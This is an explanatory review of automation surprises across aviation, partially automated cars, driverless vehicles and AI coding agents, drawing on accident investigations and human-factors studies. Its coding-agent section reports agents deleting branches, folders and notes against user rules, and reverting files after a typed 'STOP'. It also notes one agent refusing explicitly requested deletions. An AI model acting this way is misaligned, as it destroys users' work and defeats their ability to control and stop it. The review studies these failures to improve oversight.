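De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports may be unreliable, but they call the possibility that pilots remembered events in a way that protected their self-esteem "slightly far-fetched". They relied on what pilots said about trust because previous researchers had found no strong link between trusting automation and monitoring it poorly. That finding is also a problem for the complacency theory, which depends on such a link.

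The investigators' judgements in PARC/CAST are a partial check on the pilots' own reports. Investigators found overconfidence in about a quarter of the accidents, close to the 21% of events in which Dutch pilots admitted to too much trust. The agreement may be a coincidence, since one figure comes from accidents and the other mostly from harmless events. Investigators also know how the flight ended, so they can easily mistake a pilot's error for overconfidence.

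The two theories can both be true. Too much trust could explain why some pilots in the Boeing 747 eye-tracking study never looked at an important mode label. It does not explain as well why others looked straight at the label and did nothing. The Dutch survey is good evidence that pilots do not see complacency as the main cause of their surprises, but weak evidence about whether they are right.

### What counts as an automation failure

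Researchers cannot agree on how often automation fails if they define failure differently. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that some definitions are too narrow and others too broad.

Under a narrow definition, automation fails only when part of it stops working as specified. This excludes the software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had specified. A broad definition counts any unexpected behaviour as a failure, so it includes every automation surprise, even when an aircraft correctly follows a mistyped route.

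Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification between these extremes:

- **Elementary failures** are losses of function, as when an autopilot loses power.
- **Systemic failures** occur when automation works as intended but in conditions its designers did not allow for, or when it acts on bad information without detecting the problem.
- **Interaction breakdowns** occur when automation works but does not give its operator adequate support, for instance because it has entered a hidden mode.

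They put human and organisational slips in a separate group. The 737 MAX crashes would probably count as systemic failures, and Degani's trouble with the cruise control as an interaction breakdown. Other cases are harder to place. At Nagoya, for example, the first officer triggered go-around mode through a slip, but the lever's position made that slip easy.

Skraaning and Jamieson wanted experimenters to study a wider range of failures. Someone who tests how people react when an autopilot suddenly shuts down learns little about how they would handle one that keeps flying on false information. In the second case, the operator first has to discover the problem.

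Their paper drew fifteen commentaries. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to widen the idea further by treating each failure as part of a system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed to the idea's limits as the system's boundaries expand and saw benefits in having more than one definition. Both views are reasonable, since few accidents in this literature have a single cause. But if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, experimenters can no longer use the term to decide what to test.

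Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, in *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), thought that Skraaning and Jamieson had sorted failures by their visible symptoms, and offered four classes based on how people and automation interact. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), was less interested in classifying failures and thought the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface should show what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it performs as designed but the flight still gets into trouble. This fits the evidence on surprises well, because a crew needs to know what the aircraft will do next whether or not the automation has technically failed.

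The number of failures, though, depends heavily on how failure is defined. Automation failed in at most about a quarter of the cases that Trippe and Mauro could trace under the narrow definition, but in all of them under the broad one.

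## Predicting automated driving and AI agents

The narrow definition of failure applies only if somebody specified what the automation should do. Engineers wrote the rules of the autopilots in the earlier cases, so an investigator could usually look up why an aircraft had kept climbing. Machine learning instead produces much of the software that recognises objects on the road and most of an AI agent's behaviour. A program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers can read those numbers but mostly can't use them to predict what the system will do next.

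### What changes when behaviour is learned

Rushby's model of the MD-88's autopilot had 16 combinations of settings, few enough for a computer to search them all. A computer can't search all possible camera images, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Designers have to test the system on a sample of images and infer how it will handle the rest, so they have no complete list of modes to put in a manual or check for traps. A car's software may behave differently in bright sun and in shade. This resembles a change of mode, but nobody designed or named the mode, and the display doesn't show it.

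Similar inputs can also give different outputs. Suppose a car brakes whenever its software estimates at least a 50% chance that something is in the way. A shadow that raises the estimate from 49% to 51% will make the car brake, even though the road looks just as empty to the driver.

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Language models usually pick each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same request can lead an agent to take different actions on different days. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to surprise the user. If each step of a 100-step task independently has a 99% chance of being what the user would have expected, the chance that all 100 steps are is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

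People can often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and this reasoning is a kind of mode display. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Learned components usually run inside ordinary software, with switches, modes and permissions that people designed. The three design patterns that trouble pilots can all occur in that software, so users may face the same kinds of surprise that pilots do, as well as new kinds from the learned components.

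### Which kind of assistance is on

About 28% of the cars newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation, according to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. These cars can steer and control their speed at the same time, which the standards body SAE International classifies as Level 2. The driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road constantly and step in without being prompted. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself and alerts the driver to take over when it meets something it cannot handle. Drivers in the simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving* had eight seconds to respond to such an alert. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a set area.

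People might confuse Level 2 and Level 3 cars because both can follow a motorway bend while the driver does nothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, surveyed owners of cars from four manufacturers. Many whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for long periods. Most owners also thought their system would keep working if they steered a little, although the Tesla and General Motors systems of the time switched off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers who were used to a system that switches off were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in a tricky situation. This suggests that drivers had learned the habit from using the automation, though people who prefer to leave the steering alone may also have been more likely to choose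 cars with such systems.

Some cars have more than one Level 2 mode. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, has two, and an icon on the instrument panel shows which is active.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Most roads with clear lane markings | Certain mapped highways |
| How the car checks on the driver | Force on the steering wheel, and where the driver is looking | Where the driver is looking |
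| Highest cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to hands-required mode. This is an indirect mode change, since the driver asked only for more speed.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles at night. The first, in San Antonio on 24 February 2024, killed the driver of a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway. The second, in Philadelphia eight days later, killed two people whose cars had stopped in the left lane. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

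Mode confusion does not seem to explain the San Antonio crash. The car recorded ten minutes of the trip, ending about five and a half minutes before the impact. In that time it switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it went from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert, and both times the driver's hands were on the wheel within two seconds. The driver could keep up with changes that the car displayed an alert for, but a Level 2 car gives no alert when it fails to recognise an obstacle.

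### A condition that drivers were not told about

The Fords were travelling at about 75 and 72 mph. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the Ford brake unnecessarily. "Stationary" means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving, so at these speeds the cruise control could respond to a car that braked to a halt in front of it, but not to one that had stopped before coming into range.

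Ford's manual does not mention this limit. It warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but says the separate automatic emergency braking system can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed, with reduced performance in some conditions. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

Experience could easily mislead a driver into believing that the car brakes for whatever is in front. In everyday traffic, nearly every vehicle the car has to slow down for is moving or was moving a moment ago, so this rule would hold hundreds of times before it failed, like the simplified rules Javaux described. The NTSB makes a similar point about drivers who build up trust on easy stretches of road, though it did not test what Ford owners believe about stopped cars.

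It nevertheless concluded that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either crash. That seems too strong, because the investigators found no evidence of how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise, and neither driver could have learned about the 65 mph limit from the manual. Still, knowing about the limit would have helped only a driver who was looking at the road.

### Taking over too late

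The San Antonio driver could probably have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds before the impact. The car warned the driver twice about looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station, and looked at the road for no more than about one second.

The monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In Philadelphia, the system also recorded a driver as watching the road, although the camera showed the driver facing forward and apparently holding a phone up in the line of sight. Both systems worked as specified, but they measured where the driver's eyes pointed, not whether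 the driver could predict anything.

The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance on the automation in both cases. The Philadelphia driver was also well over the legal alcohol limit and driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The San Antonio car recorded the driver's gaze separately from the failure to brake, which is better evidence of inattention than most arguments about complacency have. The evidence that automation caused the inattention is weaker, since people also look at navigation screens and phones when they drive manually. Investigators inferred the cause from the length and pattern of the glances, which they thought a driver would risk only if the car seemed able to drive itself.

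The drivers probably also reacted slowly because they didn't expect a stopped car. NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of traffic. When half of the clips contained a hazard, people could often spot it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. Stopped cars on a highway at night are much rarer than 1 in 100.

Takeover experiments are hard to apply to ordinary driving. In the simulator study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car silently followed a path towards a motorcycle, and the driver had to notice and intervene. The experimenters staged a failure like this in every automated trial and told participants that the system might cause collisions. Participants therefore had much more reason to watch the car than a driver whose car has driven well for a year.

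Manufacturers seem to give their customers very different ideas of what to expect. In another IIHS survey that NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three makes. IIHS also found that cars with Level 2 systems had crash rates no lower than similar cars with only collision warnings and emergency braking. It studied older models from two manufacturers, so newer systems might do better or worse.

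### Braking for nothing

Ford's limit reduces one kind of surprise but adds another. Tesla owners have had the opposite problem, with cars braking hard on empty roads. In June 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a four-year investigation of this "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars from 2021 and 2022, or roughly one for every 27 cars, and no crashes.

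In a typical report, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while its cruise control or driver assistance was on. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, which overrode the braking. This was a good correction as long as they were right that nothing was ahead. The cars' emergency braking comes with a sound and a visible warning, but this slowing was a separate function, so drivers had to judge for themselves whether the car had detected something they had missed.

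Part of the pattern fitted a change Tesla made in mid-2021, when it dropped radar and began to rely on cameras alone. Someone who had learned when an older Tesla would brake could not safely assume that a new one would do the same. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have worked, but NHTSA also noticed that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage, so part of the decline may have occurred only because owners stopped reporting.

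A driver following the Tesla has to predict it too, and has even less to go on. If the follower brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap between the cars shrinks by

lost distance = change in speed × delay

If the car ahead slows by 20 mph and the driver behind responds 1.6 seconds later, the gap shrinks by about 47 feet during the delay. At 65 mph, a driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 191 feet, which is enough. One following half a second behind has 48 feet, which is barely enough. The absence of crashes suggests that most drivers left more room than that or responded sooner, and that the braking was usually milder, but we can't infer from it how surprised they were.

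### A driverless car that stopped and then went

Waymo's cars have no driver who could be surprised, but other people still rely on predicting what the cars will do. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another human driver had passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody was hurt.

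The software first made the right choice, but a human assistant's answer reversed it. The assistant was more than a thousand miles away and had been called in without having watched the scene develop. Bainbridge had warned about putting people in this position. The stakes were high because a child who sees a car stop for a bus has good reason to expect it to stay there.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and December 2025, when Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had finished installing the software fix on 17 November. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the installation was complete.

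The count does not prove that the update failed, because more time passed after the update than before it, and people may have begun to look out for such incidents. The count also includes incidents with different causes. An update that makes the car stop for every school bus would not have prevented the 12 January incident, since that car did stop. None of these investigations measured what pedestrians or other drivers expected the automated car to do, so the idea that people misjudge such cars is plausible but supported here only by indirect evidence.

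### Coding agents and the limits of a rule

Supervising an AI coding agent is a different job. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and sends code to shared storage. It may take hundreds of actions before the developer looks at the result. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied what people had been relying on when an agent did something they thought they had ruled out.

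Yan looked at public problem reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A search found 1,161 candidates, and a script ranked them by whether they seemed to mention a serious action, an expectation about control and an attempt to recover. Yan screened 106 and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail, checking the explanation against the product's source code where possible. For each episode, Yan compared the boundary the person had relied on with what the software enforced.

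| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control existed, but the person could not see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The person treated a written instruction as if the software enforced it | 5 | A request to see a list before any deletion did not stop the agent from deleting |
| The person did not know the agent could do something | 5 | The agent put the user's sign-in email address into saved code |
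| The person understood a control correctly, but it did not hold | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands, and the agent deleted a branch of the code anyway, twice |

The case behind the first row shows how such a gap can stay hidden. A Claude Code user had put safety rules in the folders they applied to, as the product's documentation allowed. In one operating mode, the software told the agent to prefer typed commands for reading and writing files, but the rules did not load when it used them. One command wrote an invisible faulty character into a file, which then went into the shared code and the backups. The user noticed days later, and restoring the backup brought the fault back.

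Everything there worked as its makers intended, an explanation Woods and Sarter had often heard from aircraft designers. Another user switched on a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing. It disabled the user's own checks and permissions for three days without telling the user, while the product's diagnostic tool reported no problem. Hidden mode changes like this also occurred in older automation and do not require machine learning.

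Poor visibility could also make an agent do too little. Some users gave Codex full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it refused to delete files even when they explicitly told it to. A hidden setting for the individual task overrode the visible one. Because the users had turned approvals off, they could not approve the deletion.

### Stopping an agent

Nobody in the 30 episodes reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before the action had further effects, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. Attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight. Five people did not try to intervene, and the outcome of the other three episodes is unknown.

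One Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits that nobody had asked for and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that restored the files to an earlier saved version, without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. The user presumably wanted it to do nothing more, but it behaved as though it had been told to undo its edits. Unlike a stop button that cuts off a program, a typed "STOP" is text for the model to interpret, and the agent can respond to it with another action.

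Other corrections caused similar cascades. In one Codex episode, part of the software reported an error although another part had already completed the change. The error message prompted the user to try again, which duplicated the work. The crew of the USS John S. McCain had likewise responded to a failure that had not happened. Another user pressed "Continue" after a safety block, and the logs show the task ending the same way 15 times.

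Resuming an interrupted task could also mislead people. Some Codex users who did so saw an old point in the conversation and risked repeating work they had finished. The later work was still on the disk, but the program had failed to read a usage figure stored as 82.0, because it accepted only whole numbers there, and the displayed history got stuck at that point. OpenAI's developers merged a fix that prevents new cases but does not repair histories that are already stuck.

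After such episodes, people tended to look for a mechanism they could inspect instead of trusting the agent to follow a rule. One added a check that runs before every file write. Another refused to press "Continue" until they knew what the agent would repeat.

Yan cautions that these numbers are not rates. The sample was purposive: Yan chose episodes that were documented well enough to reconstruct. The episodes came from only 24 distinct technical problems, and Yan was still finding new problems in each batch of reports when the search ended. One person did all the coding, with an AI assistant suggesting categories, and did not do a planned consistency check. The split between 17 and 3 depends on this person's judgement about what each control was supposed to do. For one of the three broken controls, a schedule limited to 17 runs that apparently ran 116 times, the only evidence is a user's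 own reading of the logs.

The zero for noticing in advance doesn't show how often people catch problems in time, because the sample included only reports of things that had already gone wrong and had real consequences. A developer who read a dangerous command and refused to approve it would have had no such incident to report.

### Updates that make good predictions wrong

Even a user who has learned what a system gets right can lose that knowledge overnight. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They called an update compatible if the new version still gets right what the old one got right, and measured compatibility as

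compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned to recognise the other 20 and handles them without mistakes. Together they get all 100 right. An update then raises the model's accuracy to 90%, but its 10 errors all fall among the 80 cases that the user has learned to trust. The updated model is still right in 70 of those 80 cases, a compatibility of 87.5%. If the user keeps checking only the original 20, the pair now get 90 right, 10 fewer than before the update, even though the model is more accurate.

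The numbers here are invented, but Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment where people decided when to accept a simulated system's advice. They also trained ordinary models to predict things such as credit risk, and found that giving them more data often introduced new errors. The loss should shrink as users learn where the new version makes mistakes, but it may not shrink much if another update arrives first.

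A language model can do so many things that users have to predict how it will do on tasks they have never given it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied these predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their view of how it would answer another, collecting about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. People generalised in fairly consistent ways, presumably much as they would about another person. For instance, someone who answers a hard physics question can probably do simple arithmetic. The models' abilities did not always follow this pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes had made people overconfident in it.

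Models have improved a lot since then, so the errors in that study are mostly out of date. It is less clear whether people's guesses have improved. Users get less practice at predicting a model's failures when it seldom fails, and its earlier behavior can be a poor guide to what it will do next, even within one session. In one of Yan's episodes, a Claude Code agent had moved files to the trash, where they could be recovered. When it later tried to move some folders and failed, it permanently deleted them instead, and the user lost five projects.

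*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people how a model works improves their predictions of what it will do. The 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use one, and the others watched a video that also explained how it worked. Everyone then wrote a job application letter with the assistant, which the experimenters had set to make spelling or grammar mistakes in some of its suggestions. The people who had heard the explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

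Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. They may be right, but in an earlier preliminary test with eight people, those who had heard the explanation did better. Of the suggestions they accepted, 11% contained errors, against 22% for the others. The experimenters had also planted the mistakes at a fixed rate, so knowing how a language model works could not have helped anyone predict them. The result is a reason not to assume that every explanation will help, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that pilots need to know which conditions make their autopilot change mode.

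### How much carries over from the cockpit

We can be fairly confident that drivers using automation also detect problems late. The San Antonio driver, like the crews who flew through their assigned altitudes, had the information available but was looking elsewhere. Many people using coding agents discovered a problem from its effects, which is a good sign that late detection happens there too, but nobody can yet estimate how often. Airline researchers can calculate a rate by dividing surprises by flights, but complaints to a regulator and public problem reports don't come with a count of uneventful trips and tasks.

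Monitoring AI agents may erode the skills that monitoring requires, but this is still a hypothesis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) states it as "Oversight degrades the overseer", which applies Bainbridge's argument about process plants to AI. The concern is reasonable, because a developer who no longer writes code may struggle to judge an agent's work. But pilots' manual flying skills can decline over years, and coding agents have not been in wide use for long. Testing the hypothesis would require studies that follow the same developers over time.

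Findings about startle and split-second reactions should matter more for drivers than for people using AI agents at a desk. A developer can usually halt an agent and spend an hour reading its logs, whereas nobody can pause an aircraft. Yet an agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can read the command. Users of coding agents need a separate, undamaged copy of their work to recover from such mistakes, much as pilots needed height to recover from a wrong correction. The Gemini CLI user whose rules failed got the deleted branch back from a remote copy. Another Gemini CLI user had asked to see a list of old notes before the agent deleted any of them, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup.

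## What makes automation more predictable

A backup copy or extra altitude limits the damage after automation surprises an operator. Designers, airlines and regulators can also act before the surprise, by giving automation fewer ways to change mode, showing operators the changes that remain, and preparing them for the ones they miss. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

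### Simpler logic

In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, the NASA researcher Charles Billings (1996) made predictability a principle of cockpit design. He reasoned that pilots are responsible for the flight and so must be in command, which requires them to stay involved and informed and to monitor the automation. They monitor it by comparing what it does with a mental model of what it normally does. If its normal behaviour is hard to foresee, a failure won't stand out.

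The most direct way to follow this principle is to build fewer automated modes, because each one can confuse operators. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tells designers to automate a task because it helps the user, not because the technology exists.

Designers can also make the remaining modes behave alike. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes two ways of climbing in an MD-80 airliner. In flight level change mode, the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude. In vertical speed mode it does not, which makes sense to an engineer because that mode is meant to hold a rate of climb. (On the MD-88 in Palmer's study, the aircraft levelled off in vertical speed mode only if the capture setting was armed.) If every climbing mode levelled off at the selected altitude, pilots who applied one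 mode's rule to another would usually be right. A pilot who wanted to climb further would only have to select a higher altitude first. Designers can then use formal checking to find out whether the simpler design could surprise pilots in new ways.

Removing a protective function has a bigger drawback. Before the FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS, the software that had pushed the nose down in both crashes. MCAS now compares two sensors, operates only once each time the nose gets too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. If the sensors disagree, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. The crew has one less thing to predict, but the aircraft lacks the handling MCAS was meant to provide. This seems a good trade-off, because an airliner rarely flies with its nose that high and the old version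 could crash the aircraft.

Removing automation that sometimes surprises crews can cause more accidents than it prevents. Nobody has a good count of the accidents that automation prevents, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a stall protection system prevents four accidents in every hundred million flights and causes one by surprising the crew. Removing it would prevent that one accident but allow the other four, a net increase of three. The designer would do better to keep the protection and make its actions easier to notice.

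### Showing operators what comes next

Better displays can help with the mode changes that designers decide to keep. In *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues describe a study by Sherry and Mauro of 19 accidents in which airline crews lost control. The cockpits had not given the crews the cues they needed to step in. In some cases the automation had dealt with a faulty sensor without alerting anyone, or had responded in a way that masked the problem.

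A display can also be accurate but ambiguous. On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam with a faulty radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. According to Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, the crew knew about the fault but did not realise that the autothrottle was using the false reading. The autothrottle reduced thrust as it would just before touchdown, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The mode display used the same label for this behaviour as for another that the crew would have expected at that point in the approach, so they could not have told the two apart from the label.

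Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposed an "interpreter" display that shows in a simple picture what the autoflight system is doing now and what it will do next. Pilots would no longer have to work this out from a row of mode labels. The display would be added to existing cockpits. Mumaw called this Plan B because manufacturers had changed very little, even though researchers had already produced interfaces that reduced confusion and errors.

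Mumaw blames economics for manufacturers' caution about changing the interface. A pilot needs a qualification, or type rating, for each type of airliner. If a new version is similar enough to the old one, pilots can fly both under the same rating, which saves airlines a lot of training. A redesigned interface could mean that pilots need a separate rating, and it may also delay the aircraft's approval. There is also a safety argument for caution, because a new interface makes some of what pilots have learned wrong, as a software update can. But that argument is weaker for an extra display that leaves the old controls alone. Mumaw's display is promising, but there isn't much evidence for it yet because Mumaw had done only initial evaluation work.

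Autopilots usually warn pilots after disconnecting. AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* reports a more modest recommendation, based on crashes in 2009, that autopilots should get the pilot's acknowledgement first. This would have helped a crew like the one at Perth, whose warning lasted one second. It would work less well when the autopilot disconnects because it has lost the data it needs, as on Air France 447. Designers would have to give the autopilot something safe to do while it waits.

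### What the transparency experiments found

Researchers call automation transparent if people can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found 17 experiments from 2000 to the start of 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. About half were military, and in many, people supervised drones or judged plans that a computer had proposed. The table gives examples of the results.

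| Outcome | Better with more transparency | No clear difference | Worse with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones | Spotting targets while monitoring a robotic squad member | – |
| Response time | Reacting to faults in a nuclear plant; steering drones away from hazards | Answering proposals in one drone study | Answering proposals in another drone study |
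| Workload | Running a nuclear plant with feedback on individual components | Judging plans for several unmanned vehicles | Reading displays with more text |
| Noticing abnormal readings | Running a nuclear plant with feedback on individual components | – | Monitoring automation that ran the whole plant |

Van de Merwe and colleagues saw an overall trend in favour of transparency. Only two experiments found that it increased workload, even though extra information takes effort to read. But 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without experience of the job, and some had as few as ten participants.

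The nuclear results come from Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which, unusually, tested licensed operators in a full plant simulator. In the first two experiments, the displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and a voice announced some of it. Operators responded faster and found the work easier. In the third, one automatic system started up the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators did no better overall, noticed fewer abnormal readings, and checked less.

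The separate displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. If so, Mumaw's interpreter might do the same, since it would also be an extra display. But the third experiment changed both the type of automation and where the information appeared, so either change could explain the result.

Counting favourable studies can also mislead, because it treats a tiny benefit in a small study like a large benefit in a big one. A meta-analysis instead combines the sizes of the effects. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This does not rule out an effect, since transparency may help in some designs and not in others, as the nuclear experiments roughly suggest.

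Several later experiments had better results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants who saw more of the automation's reasoning made more accurate decisions, reached correct ones faster and reported less workload. Telling them how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also found that transparency improved accuracy and speed and reduced workload, while feedback meant to correct people's level of trust did not improve accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, letting people choose how much information to see did not help either.

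Time pressure is a bigger concern, because operators usually have little time after a surprise. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They were less accurate with 12 seconds. Transparency improved accuracy but did not eliminate the harm from having less time.

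These experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about automation surprises. In most of them, the automation proposed an action and waited for an answer, or the participant knew that watching it was the main task. By contrast, the captain in Palmer's study had a tenth of a second between the autopilot's mode change and the next command, and did not know there was anything to evaluate. The experiments also usually added information in layers, first the automation's plan, then its reasons, then its expected results, which makes it hard to isolate the value of predictions. In one study that did separate them, a robot either reported what it saw and how it was turning, or added that it was turning to avoid a collision. The added information did not improve people's awareness of the situation, perhaps because they had already guessed why a robot would turn away from an obstacle.

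### When explanations make people check less

An explanation can make people more willing to agree with a machine without making them better at judging it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some experiments, people made less accurate decisions when the automation was more transparent, because they tended to accept its advice.

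In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but participants checked the advice less often and risky decisions slowed them down less. Loft and colleagues counted less checking as a benefit. It saves time if the display has already told people what they would have checked, but it is dangerous if a good explanation has only made them feel that they know it.

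In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved people's decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation to rely on. People without one seemed to study the information more closely, but their decisions didn't improve. This is encouraging for designers who want to offer both, though it also suggests that raw information about a system is hard to use without help.

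There is more evidence on generative AI, but it is less direct. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain, and the gain was larger in studies where the AI gave explanations. That comparison was exploratory, and those studies may also have used easier tasks or better systems. A higher average score also doesn't show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a good system will usually improve too.

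A display that shows what the automation will do next therefore seems more likely to help than one that explains why. A pilot who sees that the aircraft will climb through 5,000 feet can compare this with the controller's instruction. An explanation of why the autopilot has chosen its present mode may be just as accurate but gives the pilot less to check. This conclusion is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, because the transparency experiments seldom compared the two kinds of display directly.

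### Making automation a better partner

Even a clear display only helps the operator predict the machine, not the other way around. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that people and machines that share a task need to be mutually predictable, so that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. They also need to be directable, meaning that one can change what the other is doing when priorities change. At Nagoya, the crew could predict little of what the autopilot would do with the stabiliser, and the autopilot corrected for the first officer's push as if it were a disturbance.

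*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) turns ideas like these into 14 rules of thumb for designers. One says that a display should show the current mode, the system's goal in that mode, and the conditions that will make it switch to another. Under this rule, Degani's car would have shown that the cruise control was still on and would take over at 40 miles per hour. Another says that users should be able to predict the system's next actions and how the system itself is changing over time. A third says that a display should reveal when the automation's information about the world is wrong, even if the automation has not detected the error. This last rule is by far the hardest to follow, because the designer has to show the evidence the automation is using beside other evidence that might contradict it, without knowing in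 advance which will be wrong.

Jalaeian and colleagues drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them on real designs. The trial tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules, but not whether the resulting products surprise people less, which Jalaeian and colleagues say still needs to be studied. Van de Merwe and colleagues likewise found no experiments on an earlier design model built around observability, predictability and directability.

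One of the 14 rules, that automation must defer to people and let them take full control, is more doubtful. It would have helped the 737 MAX crews, who are given as the example. But a collision near Lake Constance in southern Germany in July 2002 shows that deferring to people can also be dangerous. As a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 approached each other, their automatic collision avoidance systems instructed the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. A human controller, who did not know this, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended and hit each other.

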